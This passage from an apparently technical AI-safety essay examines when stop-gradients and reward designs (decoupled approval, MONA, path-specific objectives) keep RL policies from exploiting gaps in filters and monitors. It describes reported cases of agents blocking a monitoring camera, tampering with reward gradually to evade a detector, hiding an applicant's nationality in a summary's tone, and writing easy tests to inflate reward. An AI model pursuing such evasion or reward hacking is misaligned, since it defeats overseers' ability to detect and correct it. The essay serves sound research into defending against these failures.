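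Even a rising rate might only reflect growing ability. To attribute it to optimisation pressure, the engineers would need to know whether attempts that passed the filter earned more reward than those that failed. A stronger test would be to train a second model with the gap closed, then test both with it open. If both passed equally often, the reward for passing would not explain the rise.

Outsiders may get some of this information. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining, among other things, the claim that training did not give OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It will have access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of behaviour the monitors flagged. Apollo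 plans to publish a report on training incentives, but OpenAI can ask it to withhold confidential evidence, so readers may see the conclusion without the rates that support it.

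## Which claims about stop-gradients hold, and under what conditions

Blocking the gradient through a filter does not stop a policy from learning to exploit it, but several narrower claims are true. Only some of them depend on the stop-gradient. In the other cases, there is no optimisation pressure on the filter for a different reason, such as a reward that does not depend on what the filter lets through, and a stop-gradient makes no difference.

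### The filter's own weights can stay fixed

A stop-gradient keeps the policy's reward from changing the filter's weights under four conditions. The filter must share no weights with the policy, and the learning method must not change the filter's weights in another way, as an evolution strategy can. The filter must also not be retrained on data the policy generated, and the policy's actions must not be able to reach the files or hardware that hold the filter. If engineers freeze the filter, the stop-gradient gives its weights no further protection.

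Fixed weights guarantee only that the filter gives the same output for the same input, and a policy may be able to change the input. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should be able to score only once. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view with one box, then pushed both boxes into the hole.

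A filter can also fail even when its weights and view are intact. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to collect apples in a simulated 3D room. The room stored the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could move. An agent trained with a form of Q-learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes.

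The researchers then trained a neural network on labelled examples to detect tampering. They reduced the reward in proportion to the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that estimate exceeded 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. A new agent that trained against the detector tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. It had learned to alternate between the two blocks and move each a little at a time.

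The rise from 78% to 84% means little, because results for these agents varied by 20 percentage points between runs. The difference between no misses and 46% is much larger. The detector affected the agent only through the reward and the end of the episode, so its high accuracy on another agent's behaviour was poor evidence of how it would perform under optimisation pressure.

### Learning is usually slower without derivatives

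A learner that receives only reward values generally needs more data than one with accurate derivatives. Suppose an action is a list of *d* numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an adjustable mean, currently 0. The reward is their sum, so the true derivative with respect to each mean is 1. The pathwise estimator gives exactly 1 from a single draw.

The score-function estimator multiplies the whole reward by each number in turn. Each result is also 1 on average, but its variance is *d* + 1 because the reward includes the randomness in all the other numbers. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 takes 200 draws when *d* = 1 and 10,100 when *d* = 100.

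Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, worked out how this cost grows for convex problems, in which the loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in. Their method moves the weights *θ* a small distance *u* in a random direction *z* and compares two values of the loss *f*:

( *f*(*θ* + *uz*) − *f*(*θ*) ) *z* / *u*

The fraction measures the slope in only one direction. Averaged over random directions, the estimate approaches the full gradient as *u* shrinks, but the squared length of a single estimate is typically about *d* times that of the gradient. With this much noise, a learner needs about *d* times as many steps as it would with the full gradient.

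To come within *ε* of the best possible loss, a learner needs on the order of 1/*ε*² steps with gradients and *d*/*ε*² with pairs of loss values. With one loss value per step, the worst case takes at least on the order of *d*²/*ε*² steps. For *d* = 1,000 and *ε* = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, these come to 100, 100,000 and 100 million steps. Both values in a pair must come from the same random conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

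These bounds apply to the hardest problems of their kind, so they do not predict how long a gap will go unexploited. Evolution strategies have fine-tuned large language models with only 30 altered copies per update, which would be infeasible if the number of evaluations needed grew in proportion to the number of weights. If a policy already learns through the score-function estimator, adding a stop-gradient to the filter does not slow its learning.

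Derivatives can also lose their advantage, because the pathwise estimator is wrong when rewards jump and can give a zero gradient under action aliasing. Suh and colleagues proposed blending it with the score-function estimator so that a learner uses derivatives only where they are trustworthy. Onoda and colleagues found that an earlier method of this kind needed tuning for each task and used data inefficiently, because it detected jumps with the noisy score-function estimate. They introduced a simpler test that stays reliable with few samples.

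A policy that follows a critic's derivatives depends on the critic's accuracy. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2026) compared two gradient estimators on a two-dimensional test function. The score-function estimator produced erratic updates, while the pathwise estimator was stable with either the true function or an accurate learned model of it. With an inaccurate model, the pathwise updates were also steady, but a 2025 preprint of the paper notes that they converged on the wrong solution. The full method, which trains a critic only on the current policy's data, learned robotics tasks from less data than standard score-function methods.

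A critic of this kind could speed up the discovery of a gap once some gap outputs have earned reward. Before that it has no data about the gap, and its slope there could point either way. (Attacks on image classifiers offer a parallel: Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that defences relying on unhelpful gradients were much weaker than they had seemed.)

### A gap has no effect until the policy samples it

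If a run never samples a gap output, every reward is the same as it would have been with the gap closed. With the same random numbers, every update is the same too. Averaged over possible samples, there is still a small amount of pressure from the start, because a softmax policy gives every output some probability.

How long a run can go without sampling the gap depends on its size. For each group of answers to the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a policy produces gap output C once in 10,000 answers and otherwise produces A, and each group has eight answers. The chance that a group contains at least one C is

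1 − 0.9999⁸ ≈ 0.0008

In 1,000 groups there is a 45% chance that C never appears. In 100,000 groups, about 80 contain it.

Of these 100,000 groups, only those 80 produce an update, because in the others all eight answers earn 0.5. All the learning therefore comes from the gap. In a group with one C, the average reward is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is about 0.165, so C gets a score of +2.65 and each A gets −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation gives C the same +2.65 even if it earns 0.51 instead of 1.

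The related claim that there is no pressure when all the compared answers earn the same reward does not always hold, even though the update is zero. Suppose the reward is pass or fail, and a group contains seven permitted answers and one gap output, all of which pass. If the gap were closed, the gap output would fail and get a score of −2.65, so the gap has cancelled an update that would have made that output rarer.

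Equal rewards can also make a repair ineffective. If a policy already produces C almost every time when engineers close the gap in the filter, a typical group contains eight blocked answers, each with a reward of 0. The policy learns nothing from such a group and starts to recover only when it happens to sample a permitted answer.

The probability of a gap output can rise before the policy has ever sampled it, because the same weights affect many outputs. Suppose a policy learns from other tasks that terse answers get higher reward, and the gap output happens to be terse. If training adds 3 to the logit of every terse answer, each one's odds against any non-terse answer rise by a factor of *e*³, or about 20. As long as terse answers remain rare overall, the gap output's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500, and about 1,600 of 100,000 groups contain one. This rise would also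 happen with the gap closed, so it isn't pressure on the filter, but it does cause the gap to start having an effect.

An experiment in *MONA* shows how sampling limits a monitor's influence and how a policy can move gradually towards an exploit. A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A frozen monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

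With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, the model's accuracy fell sharply, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. Early in training, the model used hints that required little coordination between the summary and the decision. Later it found a better strategy that depended on coordinating the two.

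In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still hid the nationality. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. If it almost never did, the monitor's score hardly varied between samples, so reversing the sign could make little difference. The result also means that the penalty probably didn't cause the model to hide the information, because the reward for correct decisions was enough to do so.

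### A reward that ignores what the filter passes removes the pressure

A gap puts pressure on a filter only through rewards that would change if the gap were closed. If designers use a score that is the same whether the gap is open or closed, the pressure is zero. Researchers have proposed several reward designs that remove this kind of dependence, mostly to solve other problems.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate state" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They draw a causal diagram of the environment, then remove the arrows through which the agent's action influences the delicate state. The agent gets the reward it would have earned if the delicate state had developed as it would under some default action.

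In the paper's simplest example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates the short way as though the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short way, because it takes the current state as given.

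They also simulated recommender systems that earn 1 per click and whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. At intervals, copies of the best-scoring systems replaced the worst. When the researchers instead calculated these scores as if the recommendations had not affected users' preferences, preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Preferences still drifted because even random recommendations change what users like in this simulation. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm.

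The method requires a causal diagram of the environment. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally cannot determine the effects it needs, so designers have to use a simulator or make further assumptions.

Another drawback of this approach is that it removes a filter's influence on what the policy learns. Suppose designers treat the filter's verdict as delicate and score every output as if the filter had passed it. The score no longer depends on whether the filter recognises C, so there is no pressure to fool the filter. But C's effects still earn 1, so the policy moves to C anyway.

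#### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues address actions that corrupt the feedback. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It executes one and asks a supervisor to evaluate the other, called the query. The update multiplies the supervisor's approval by the derivative of the log-probability of the query, not the executed action.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to work honestly or to tamper. The supervisor rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the system records. If each rating is for the executed action, tampering gets 10 and honest work gets 1. The average is 5.5, so the logit for tampering changes by 0.5 × (10 − 5.5) = +2.25. If the action being rated is instead chosen independently of the executed one, half of the ratings for each action get the extra 10. Honest work then averages 6 and tampering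 averages 5, so the logit for tampering changes by 0.5 × (5 − 5.5) = −0.25, the same as it would without corruption.

The proof works the same way. Because the corruption is independent of the query, its average contribution is the average corruption times the average of ∇log *π*, and the average of ∇log *π* is always zero. Approval also replaces the total future reward, so the supervisor must consider an action's later consequences when rating it.

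The following results are from the room with the movable blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

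Most of the improvement came from approval, which gives an agent no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. Agents trained with approval still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, and decoupling reduced that further. Decoupled policy gradients reached 6%, the same as the agent that could not alter its reward in training and so had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

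The experiment favoured the method by taking approval from a network that had already learned the task with the true reward. People would have to judge actions that the agent never took, and training used roughly 100 million steps, too many for them to rate.

The guarantee holds only if corruption affects all queries equally. A gap in a filter usually breaks this condition, because the filter misjudges C specifically. If the supervisor also rates C too highly, the policy learns to produce C whether or not the query is separate from the executed action. Decoupling therefore protects a filter from actions that disable or distort it, but not from outputs that it misjudges.

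#### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the learner maximises only the reward for its current step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. The estimate must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

In the two-step example, an ordinary learner can take the lax route for a total reward of 1.3, against 1.0 for the strict route. Suppose the overseer expects permitted behaviour in either situation and adds 0.5 to the reward for either first step. The first step then scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 on the strict route and 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 on the lax one, so the policy no longer seeks out the lax situation. But if it ends up there, C still earns 1 in a single step and A only 0.5, so the policy still exploits the gap.

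Farquhar and colleagues prove the general version using causal diagrams. At each step, a MONA learner has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but no later states or rewards. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same supervision for both. In one task, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on the researchers' own tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the researchers' tests. In the loan task, MONA reached about the highest accuracy possible without using nationality, and in the grid world it left the camera alone.

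The protection disappeared when the overseer's estimate came from real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone. The equivalent in the two-step example would be to run the second step with a policy that produces C and add the 1 it earned to the lax route, which brings the total back to 1.3.

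Approval can itself be wrong, and the theorem explicitly leaves the learner with an incentive to influence it. For example, a model could learn to make a bad plan sound good to a human rater. The method also does not prevent exploits that fit into one step, such as code that contains a list of the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

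MONA's main drawback is that the policy won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a mistake, and that MONA would probably not have found. They advise against using MONA for today's systems and suggest better monitoring instead.

### A filter added after training starts with no pressure

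If a filter was absent during training, its gaps could not have affected any update, so that training put no optimisation pressure on the filter. However, a policy that earned reward for forbidden outputs during training will still propose them, and some will get through the gaps.

Selection can begin as soon as the filter is in use, even if nobody changes the policy's weights. Suppose a policy responds to a difficult request with permitted output A 1% of the time, blocked output B 98% of the time and gap output C 1% of the time. With a single attempt, C takes effect in 1% of cases. If the system retries after each block, up to a total of ten attempts, C takes effect in 9.1% of cases. With unlimited attempts, C takes effect in half of cases. An agent that notices a block and tries another route has much the same effect, even without a retry rule.

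Developers can also select among whole models. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to deploy a system, which puts no pressure on the detector if training never used it. But suppose every model from a certain training process tampers, and the detector misses each one with an independent probability of 5%. If developers keep training new models until one passes, the chance that one passes within 20 attempts is 64%.

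Training on filtered outputs transfers the pressure to the weights, as imitating best-of-n winners did. If the next model perfectly imitates the answers that passed on the difficult request, it will produce C on half of its first attempts, up from 1%.
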